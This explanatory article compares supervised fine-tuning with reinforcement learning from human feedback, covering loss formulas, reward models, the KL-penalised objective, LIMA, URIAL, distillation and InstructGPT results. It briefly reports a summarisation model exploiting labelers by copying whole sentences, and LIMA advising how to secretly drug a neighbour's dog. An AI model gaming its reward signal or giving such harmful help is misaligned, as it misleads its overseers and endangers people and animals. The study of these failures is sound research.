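# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback compared

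## How supervised fine-tuning and RLHF each change a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) both turn a language model that predicts text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. SFT trains the model on example answers until it produces similar ones. RLHF fits a second model to people's judgements about which of two answers is better, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well on the second model. Developers who use RLHF normally run SFT first. RLHF costs more and goes wrong more easily, and since 2023 practitioners have argued over whether it adds anything that a good enough set of examples could not. Much of that argument depends on how each method changes the model's probabilities, which a short formula describes in both cases.

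### What a base model does

Both methods start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token in very large collections of text. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. The initial text is called the prompt, and the generated text is called the response.

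A base model continues the text it is given, and the continuation may not be an answer. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany, then Italy. This is a likely continuation because the first question could come from a list of quiz questions. Lambert also gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produced George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on a Llama 3.1 base model, produced the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. The base model already had the fact, and the further training changed the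 text produced around it.

Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described the same problem in GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model. He said that when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues text as a random web page might (Axios, *An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that making the model bigger does not fix this mismatch.

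Fine-tuning changes the probabilities a language model assigns to responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a language model in a way that now applies to both SFT and RLHF. The model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities in this way is called a policy and usually written π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. Comparing SFT with RLHF therefore means comparing how each changes π, that is, which responses it makes more or less likely.

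### Supervised fine-tuning: matching the demonstrations

SFT needs a set of prompts, each with a demonstration, meaning a response that the model should learn to reproduce. Training lowers this loss:

loss = −[ln π(y₁ | x) + ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the demonstration. Suppose a demonstration has three tokens and the model currently gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, which add up to a loss of about 2.53. Multiplying the probabilities first gives the same result, since the whole demonstration has probability 0.08 and −ln 0.08 is 2.53. Nearly two thirds of the loss comes from the token at 0.2, so that token has the largest effect on the training update. If its probability rises to 0.6 while the others stay the same, the loss drops to about 1.43.

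Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, applied to different text. The main change, as Lambert explains, is that developers mask the prompt. The model still processes the prompt's tokens, but they don't count toward the loss, so training improves the responses rather than the prediction of what users will type. Developers also put each conversation in a fixed format, with special markers at the start of each user and assistant turn. After enough examples, the assistant marker becomes a strong cue that an answer comes next.

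Across many demonstrations, the loss is lowest when the model gives each response a probability equal to its frequency in the data. If seven demonstrators in ten handle a prompt one way, a perfectly trained model handles it that way 70% of the time. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of both methods, relates SFT to what roboticists call behaviour cloning, which copies an expert's actions without any signal about how good those actions were.

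Copying the frequencies in the demonstrations works well when the common behavior is also the desired one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two further problems with the SFT loss. The loss does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as picking the less expected of two synonyms. It also rewards the model for putting probability on every demonstration, including careless ones. Developers can remove the careless ones before training, and much of the case for SFT depends on doing that well.

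### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF collects a different kind of data, called comparisons, which are judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of such judgements. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user might want to check. The user preferred the longer reply, and did not have to write a good answer or even say what was wrong with the bad one. Liu and colleagues argue that for many qualities, such as tone or harmlessness, choosing between two responses is far easier than writing an ideal one.

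A comparison yields an order, while training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Because only the gap matters, scores of 0, 1 and 2 predict the same comparisons as scores of 10, 11 and 12, and a score is meaningful only relative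 to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

To build the reward model, developers replace a language model's output layer with one that returns a single number, or score. They then train the model on human comparisons until the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one people preferred. The reward model can then score responses that no person has read, though each score is only an estimate of what people would have preferred.

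### The RLHF objective and its solution

It might seem natural to train the policy for the highest reward and leave it there. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show why that fails: the policy that maximises reward alone is degenerate, with all its probability on the top-scoring output. RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood when the reinforcement learning began. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one draws responses from the policy, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and averages. It is zero when the two models agree and never negative. With π₀ for the reference model, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

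average reward of responses drawn from π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for drifting from the model it started as. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for using this penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which people made their comparisons, where the reward model's scores are trustworthy. In one task, they asked labelers to judge only whether a story's continuation was happy, and relied on the penalty to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

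This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by e raised to the power of its reward divided by β, then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. If we call the resulting policy the target, the objective can be rewritten as β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and the target. Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is smallest. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is the target itself.

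Korbak and Perez interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the reward provides the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor formal framework for fine-tuning language models because it doesn't clearly separate choosing a target distribution from training the model to match it. The distinction is useful even if one doesn't accept that conclusion. It also applies to SFT, whose target is the distribution of the demonstrations.

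The RLHF target is hard to reach because Z is a sum over every possible response. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows some 10¹¹³ different continuations of just 24 tokens, the length in their storytelling tasks. That is far too many to add up, so developers instead sample responses, score them and update the policy with a reinforcement learning algorithm, which in the original systems was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A real training run may stop short of the target. In one experiment with a smaller model, the researchers could estimate the shortfall because they replaced human judgement with a known reward, a classifier that recognised positive Amazon reviews. After two million sampled continuations, PPO still fell well short of the best achievable reward, and longer training closed most of the gap.

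### One prompt, three responses

With only three possible responses, A, B and C, the sum is easy to compute, and we can compare the two methods on the same prompt. The model initially produces the responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. People's comparisons imply rewards of 0, 1 and 2, which means people prefer C to B 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time. When people write an answer themselves, however, they write A 20% of the time, B 70% and C only 10%.

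| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Reward from comparisons | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Starting probability × exp(reward) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| After RLHF with β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Share of demonstrations | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| After SFT | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The products in the third row add up to 2.79, and dividing each by that total gives the RLHF row. Average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and subtracting the KL divergence of 0.32 gives an objective of 1.03. A policy that always produced C would have a reward of 2 but a KL penalty of 1.61, so its objective would be 0.39, lower than the 0.70 without training. The probabilities also depend on β. At β = 0.5 they are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80; at β = 2 they are 0.33, 0.32 and 0.35, close to an even split.

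SFT moves the same model's probabilities toward the share of demonstrators who wrote each response. It cuts the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.10, although people like C best. People can prefer a response that they rarely write. For example, C might be a careful explanation that takes an hour to write, and B an adequate paragraph that most people write quickly instead. Copying how often people write each response doesn't capture that preference. If an editor had kept only the demonstrations of C, SFT would have trained the model to produce C every time, but the editor would have been comparing the responses by hand before training.

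Labelers can prefer a behaviour that is rare in human writing even when it is not a good one. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 human judgements of summaries, and labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of cases. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the post, which people seldom do when summarising and which the researchers had not wanted. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers also suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it was quick.

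In practice, RLHF starts from a model that has already been through SFT, so the two columns of arithmetic apply in sequence. Starting from the SFT shares of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, RLHF at β = 1 gives 0.07, 0.67 and 0.26. C's share more than doubles, but B still dominates because RLHF multiplies each response's existing probability by a factor that depends on its reward. A response that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its reward, and one that starts at a billionth will probably never be sampled, so it will never be scored. Developers do SFT first largely because it makes reasonable answers likely enough to be sampled.

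### Whose responses the model learns from

Besides the signal, the two methods usually differ in the text they train on. SFT on human demonstrations uses off-policy data, meaning responses that didn't come from the model being trained. RLHF uses on-policy data, which the model has just generated. Jiang and colleagues treat this as the key distinction between SFT and reinforcement learning, and it affects how each method updates the model. An SFT step raises the log-probability of a demonstration, giving each demonstration full weight. A basic reinforcement learning step instead adjusts the log-probability of a response the model has sampled, in proportion to its reward, so a response with a negative reward becomes less likely. Plain SFT has no such downward push because it never shows the model a response marked as bad.

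A known weakness of off-policy training, such as SFT, is that errors can compound when the model generates text. During SFT, the model always predicts the next token of text that a demonstrator wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, and one odd token can lead it into a passage unlike any demonstration, where further odd tokens are more likely. On-policy training exposes the model to its own partial text, including any odd tokens.

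The loss does not determine where the data comes from. In rejection sampling, developers draw several responses from the model, keep the best by some score, and run ordinary SFT on those, so the data is on-policy or nearly so. RLHF also uses some older data. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons on responses from models that had only been through SFT, so for much of the reinforcement learning stage their reward model scored responses from a policy that had since changed. When SFT and RLHF give different results, the cause may be the human comparisons, the on-policy data, or both, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

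### Origins, and a change of reward

RLHF began with goals that people could recognise but not demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, asked contractors to compare clips, one to two seconds long, of agents playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. About an hour of human time was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to write a reward for by hand. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and found that 5,000 comparisons were enough to change its style. Stiennon and colleagues then trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and their sequence became standard: SFT, then a reward model, then PPO with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues extended it from summaries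 to instructions of every kind with InstructGPT, whose responses people preferred to those of the far larger GPT-3. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT that November, it said the training used the InstructGPT methods with slight differences in data collection. Human trainers wrote whole conversations for the SFT stage, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked alternative replies for the reward model.

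Much of the field's attention has since shifted to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that according to Lambert dates from the work on Tülu 3 in the autumn of 2024. RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests, so no person has to compare responses. The model still learns from its own samples, and the objective above applies with the check's score in place of r. If the check awards 1 to C and 0 to A and B, then at β = 1 the probability of C in the three-response example rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The method can't be used for tasks that have no such check, such as writing a condolence letter.

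Researchers and developers often write "RL" for both RLHF and RLVR. The last training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made RLVR famous, combines the two, using automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models of human preference for general requests. The distinction matters when interpreting results. If RLVR beats SFT on mathematics, that is evidence for training a model on its own scored responses, but not for using human comparisons to produce the score, because the experiment included none.

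## The case that supervised fine-tuning is enough

The argument for stopping at supervised fine-tuning rests on the idea that the base model has already learned the facts and skills behind a good answer in pretraining. If so, fine-tuning only has to make the model answer in the right manner, and a small set of careful demonstrations should be enough. A reward model and a reinforcement learning loop would then be an expensive way to get what an editor could get by choosing good examples.

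In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which they call alignment, teaches it which formats to use with users. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a strong base model. That could be false even if the hypothesis is true, because a model might have an ability but need many examples to bring it out. Much of the later dispute is about this possibility.

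### A thousand examples against RLHF-trained systems

To test the corollary, Zhou and colleagues assembled 1,000 demonstrations, totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from an existing instruction dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on this set, without comparisons or reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA, for "less is more for alignment".

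The test used 300 new prompts, of which the researchers wrote 230 and took 70 from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response beside a rival's and marked one as better, or neither as significantly better. Zhou and colleagues count ties together with wins:

| Rival | Rival's training | LIMA equal or better | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | RLHF | 65% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | Not specified | 58% | 42% |
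| Claude (Anthropic) | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | RLHF | 43% | 57% |

The results were similar when GPT-4 replaced the crowd workers as the judge, and it rated LIMA's response above its own 19% of the time.

The DaVinci003 result is the most useful for this view because it shows that a system with RLHF can perform worse than one fine-tuned on a thousand good examples. It doesn't show that RLHF adds nothing, because the systems compared started from different base models and the table doesn't separate the quality of the base model from that of the fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues also never ran RLHF on LIMA, which would have been the direct test.

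LIMA's smaller experiments fit the hypothesis better than its headline figures do. On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6, filtering the training answers for quality raised the average score by half a point, while using up to sixteen times as many answers did not raise it. LIMA's training set contained no multi-turn conversations. Adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies in live conversations from 45% to 76%. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model to converse, so it probably already had most of that ability.

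LIMA was weaker on safety. Its training set had 13 demonstrations of refusing or partly refusing a request. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user proposed secretly drugging a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and began to explain how to give it. Zhou and colleagues conceded that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that the effort of writing such careful examples is hard to scale up.

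### A prompt in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared fine-tuned models with their own base models, so both models in each pair had the same starting point. They generated a response with the fine-tuned model and checked how highly the base model ranked each token, given the tokens before it. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, which was trained with SFT and RLHF, the base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Two pairs in which the fine-tuned model was trained only with SFT gave similar results. The tokens that differed were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while the tokens that carried an answer's facts were mostly the same for both models.

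This measure overstates how closely the base model matches the fine-tuned model, because at every position the base model continues a text that the fine-tuned model has already begun. A small share of changed tokens can therefore produce a large change in behaviour. If 7% of the tokens in a 200-token response differ, one of those 14 tokens may be the "sorry" that opens a refusal, and the rest of the response follows from it.

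Lin and colleagues also showed that a prompt can produce much of the same change. Their method, URIAL, puts a general instruction and three example exchanges, 1,011 tokens in total, before the user's question in the prompt to an untuned base model. They tested it on 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 scored the responses to 800 of them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the other 200 for safety. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for the SFT version that its developer released. Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL, against 4.67 for Meta's RLHF version and 3.33 for the base model with only a simple template. With the weaker Llama-2-7B, the RLHF version scored higher, averaging 4.47 against 4.33 for URIAL.

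These scores support the hypothesis more than they support SFT, because if three examples in a prompt are enough, SFT is unnecessary too. Lin and colleagues also wrote their example answers to resemble ChatGPT's, with the question restated, a numbered list and a friendly summary, and they suggested that ChatGPT's frequent lists came from its reward model. A base model can evidently adopt a style that people like once somebody has found out what that style is, but people may have found this one partly through RLHF. Lin and colleagues wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

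### Style and ability

The main objection to this evidence is that the judges may have rewarded presentation. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and other outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But fine-tuning lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

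The models had learned the form of ChatGPT's answers. On prompts where ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the fine-tuned model 81%. A second sample from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. In one example, the fine-tuned model gave a tidy, confident and completely wrong account of how two reinforcement learning algorithms differ. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without expertise or much time can miss such errors, and LIMA's main evidence also came from crowd workers.

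Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found the same problem using LIMA's own data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. The maths-trained copy solved 46.5% of maths questions and the LIMA-trained copy 14.7%, yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging instructions, preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained copy's in 0.24%. On a test of multi-step factual questions, the judge did favour the more accurate model. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew into the thousands.

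Lambert makes a similar criticism of LIMA in his textbook. He says a few thousand examples can raise a model's results on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench or Arena, where a judge rates or compares chat responses, without a matching gain in harder skills. He gives this as the reason Meta would not train its chat models on LIMA's dataset alone. He adds that base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems do better across a range of reasoning tests, a change he considers far from superficial. This evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards rather than human comparisons.

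Defenders of SFT have good answers to much of this. Gudibande and colleagues agree that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities. When they replaced the broad conversations with some 6,000 short factual questions and answers, the 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20 to 27. All the gains that Raghavendra and colleagues measured also came from SFT. These results count against the claim that a thousand general examples are enough for every task, but they leave open whether SFT is enough when the examples are numerous and suited to the task. Unreliable crowd judgements are at least as much a problem for RLHF, because a reward model fitted to the choices of people who miss errors will give high scores to confident errors.

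Lambert's position is closer to the hypothesis than his criticism suggests. He holds that the base model sets most of a final model's potential and that post-training draws it out, but he disagrees about how much work that takes. As an example, he cites OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when the institute revised only the post-training.

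### How much information fine-tuning adds

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial", which Zhou and colleagues did not define precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure it by the length of a computer program:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with weights θ

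The program may contain fine-tuning examples, a small set of weight changes or a prompt, so LIMA and URIAL are two ways of writing a short program. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks need a very long program without the pretrained model and a short one with it. No one can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs for mathematics, translation and instruction following, using models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, roughly a hundred thousand times as much. This is a fair reply to the critics, because a model can keep improving with more examples even though the total information added is tiny compared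 with what pretraining supplied.

The same experiments also show that post-training has a large effect. A model that had only been pretrained typically needed a program of megabytes to gigabytes to reach its best performance, and after post-training it could reach the same performance with a program several orders of magnitude shorter. The measure also counts only the length of the finished program, not the effort of finding it, so a change that fits in 151 kilobytes might still take a long reinforcement learning run to discover. Defined this way, the hypothesis is about the size of the change and gives no reason to prefer SFT to RLHF for making it.

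*Represented but misread* (2026) limits the hypothesis further, with experiments that support it for how models represent a text internally but not for the model as a whole. Post-training had altered weights in the early layers and changed how the models used the text when answering a question about it, which affected the quality of their judgements.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

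Better evidence for SFT came in January 2025 from work on reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The first was reinforcement learning on the base model for over 10,000 steps, using mathematics, coding and science problems. The second was SFT alone, on about 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Training a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation.

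| Percentage solved | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B model, SFT on R1's outputs | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

SFT outperformed reinforcement learning on every test, and by more than 25 points on AIME. But the teacher had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, mostly with verifiable rewards. The comparison shows that once a developer has trained a large model with reinforcement learning, SFT is an effective way to pass the results to a small one using little compute. It doesn't show that SFT could have produced the teacher, and the student scored below the teacher on all four tests. DeepSeek expected that adding reinforcement learning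 would substantially improve the distilled models, and described both methods as indispensable to its own training. The comparison did not include RLHF, since the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning used no human preferences.

The result also fits poorly with the superficial alignment hypothesis, because 800,000 long samples are a large set and may have taught the student something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviours it would not have produced by itself. If so, SFT may be enough because it can teach a great deal when a better model is available to write the examples, which is quite different from the reason Zhou and colleagues gave.

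For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions, with reasoning and answers generated by a Google Gemini model, and discarded those that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 44.6%. The fine-tuned model's score rose to 56.7% when the researchers kept it from ending its reasoning and appended the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work.

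An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the answers in the 1,000 training examples. The model can hardly have improved by learning correct answers from them, so the examples probably worked by bringing out a way of reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues also argue that pretraining had already included a great deal of reasoning, which the fine-tuning activated, and they compare their result to LIMA's.

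The s1 evidence has limits, however. The starting model was already instruction-tuned. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME 2024, against 50.0% for the chosen 1,000 under the same conditions. But the test has only 30 problems, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so the larger set could easily have a real advantage that the test missed. The choice of examples mattered a good deal, since 1,000 random ones gave 36.7%. DeepSeek's distilled model, trained on 800 times as many examples, reached 72.6%, and Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 could ever match it.

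Developers now use distillation mainly as a first step. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert (2026) says the SFT datasets for this step usually contain around a million prompts. Training on them gives a model its initial reasoning behavior, and developers then filter further data and run extensive reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation contributed a larger share of final performance before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and expects its share to keep shrinking.

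### Why SFT is the baseline

Even developers who reject the hypothesis have practical reasons to start with SFT and compare other methods against it. SFT trains one model on a fixed dataset with a single, stable loss. If the result is poor, a developer can inspect the examples, remove the bad ones and run the same training again. In RLHF, the responses change as the policy changes, and the scores come from a second model that makes its own errors, so faults are harder to trace. But the SFT loss is an imperfect guide to response quality. Zhou and colleagues found that LIMA's responses improved while its predictions of held-out text got worse, and they had to pick the best version of the model by hand.

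Sebastian Raschka, who writes about building language models, explains how the later stages depend on SFT. When a model already follows the chat format, people can focus on finer distinctions as they compare its responses. The model also generates plausible responses, which matters because a reward model learns very little from a good answer paired with nonsense. The SFT model then usually serves as the reference model for the KL penalty. Finally, it provides a baseline for checking what the later stage improved or damaged, since a more polished style can hide a loss of accuracy. Raschka notes that this order is useful but not mathematically necessary, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model.

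Raschka would add training on comparisons only to fix a measured failure that pairs of responses capture well. If the SFT model already meets its targets on held-out prompts, further training adds labelling costs and could make the model worse, for no clear benefit. Consistent demonstrations can teach a concise style, a professional tone or a strict data format without comparisons. As an example of where comparisons help, he gives a prompt that asks for a two-sentence explanation. If one response keeps to the limit and another, equally correct, runs to a page, only a comparison would mark the long one as worse.

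## The case that human comparisons are worth the extra stages

A demonstration is only as good as the person or model that wrote it. The researchers who developed RLHF thought comparisons could take a model past that limit, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. They also valued comparisons because they judge whole answers and mark some as bad. Their published results are strong, but the RLHF models were usually trained with more labelling and computing than the SFT models they beat, so the results don't show that comparisons are the better use of a fixed budget.

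### What a comparison adds to a demonstration

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open models, argues that people can judge work they couldn't produce, just as people who are not accomplished artists can still appreciate and criticise a painting. Thomas Scialom, who led the post-training of Llama 2 and Llama 3, gave a simpler example on the podcast Latent Space in July 2024. He said he is terrible at writing haiku but can tell which of two he prefers. He also gave a medical example. Doctors sometimes make a wrong diagnosis, so a model that copies their diagnoses learns to make wrong ones too, but a doctor who sees two diagnoses side by side can easily say which is better.

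The formula for the RLHF target shows how human comparisons could lift a model above its demonstrators' usual standard. Suppose 5% of demonstrations are careless, 90% ordinary and 5% excellent, and SFT has taught the model to produce each kind at those rates. Suppose also that people's comparisons imply rewards of −3, 0 and 3 for the three kinds, which means people choose an excellent answer over an ordinary one 95% of the time. RLHF at β = 1 then changes the shares to 0.1%, 47% and 53%. This works without more excellent demonstrations, as long as the model already produces some excellent answers and people recognise them. Stiennon and colleagues thought reward modelling was most promising for tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a lot of time.

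People don't always recognise the better answer. The crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' study missed factual errors, and carefully chosen labelers disagree too. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence, so developers need a great many.

The case for judging whole answers is that the SFT loss can penalize a serious error no more than a trivial one. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether a supervised model assigned a higher probability to better summaries. In pairs of summaries from their RLHF models, the one it rated more probable was the one labelers preferred at most half the time, no better than chance, and a larger supervised model did not reliably do better. Their reward models scored the preferred summary higher 62% of the time. When the researchers reversed the participants'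 roles in human-written summaries, the larger reward model scored the original higher in 97% of cases.

Comparisons also supply examples of what to avoid, which SFT data lacks. Labelers judge the model's own responses, so responses that show a bad habit keep losing. Meta's researchers report that the worst answers gradually disappeared over rounds of training.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

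In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues provided the first strong evidence. They collected 123,169 Reddit posts whose authors had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, and fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on the summaries. Paid labelers then made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it with PPO to train models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. In the final test, labelers chose between a model's summary and the one the post's author had written.

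Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the post authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better than the smaller one. Labelers gave 45% of its summaries the top mark of seven for overall quality, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the post authors' summaries. The RLHF summaries were longer, which accounts for about a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. After an adjustment for length, labelers still preferred the larger RLHF model's summaries to the post authors' about 65% of the time.

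However, the two kinds of model learned from different people. The supervised models copied Reddit users who had summarised their own posts, and a perfect copy of those summaries would win against them 50% of the time. The RLHF models also learned from labelers whom the researchers had trained to judge summaries by detailed criteria, and similar labelers did the final judging. Part of the gain could therefore come from better-informed human effort, whether given as comparisons or as demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair test would have spent a similar amount of labeler time on high-quality demonstrations, which they could not afford. Their own data took thousands of hours of labelling, and the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

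### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues did pay for new demonstrations, which makes InstructGPT a better test. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after testing how well candidates could identify harmful or sensitive text. Most prompts came from customers using earlier, SFT-only versions of InstructGPT. Nearly half asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and most of the rest asked for answers, ideas, conversation or rewriting.

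| Stage | Training prompts | What the labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | about 13,000 | A written answer |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | A ranking of several model responses |
| PPO | about 31,000 | Nothing, since the reward model did the scoring |

The researchers applied these stages to GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. For the main evaluation, they used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and labelers compared each model's response with one from the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. From worst to best, the models ranked GPT-3, GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt containing examples, SFT, and PPO. Labelers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

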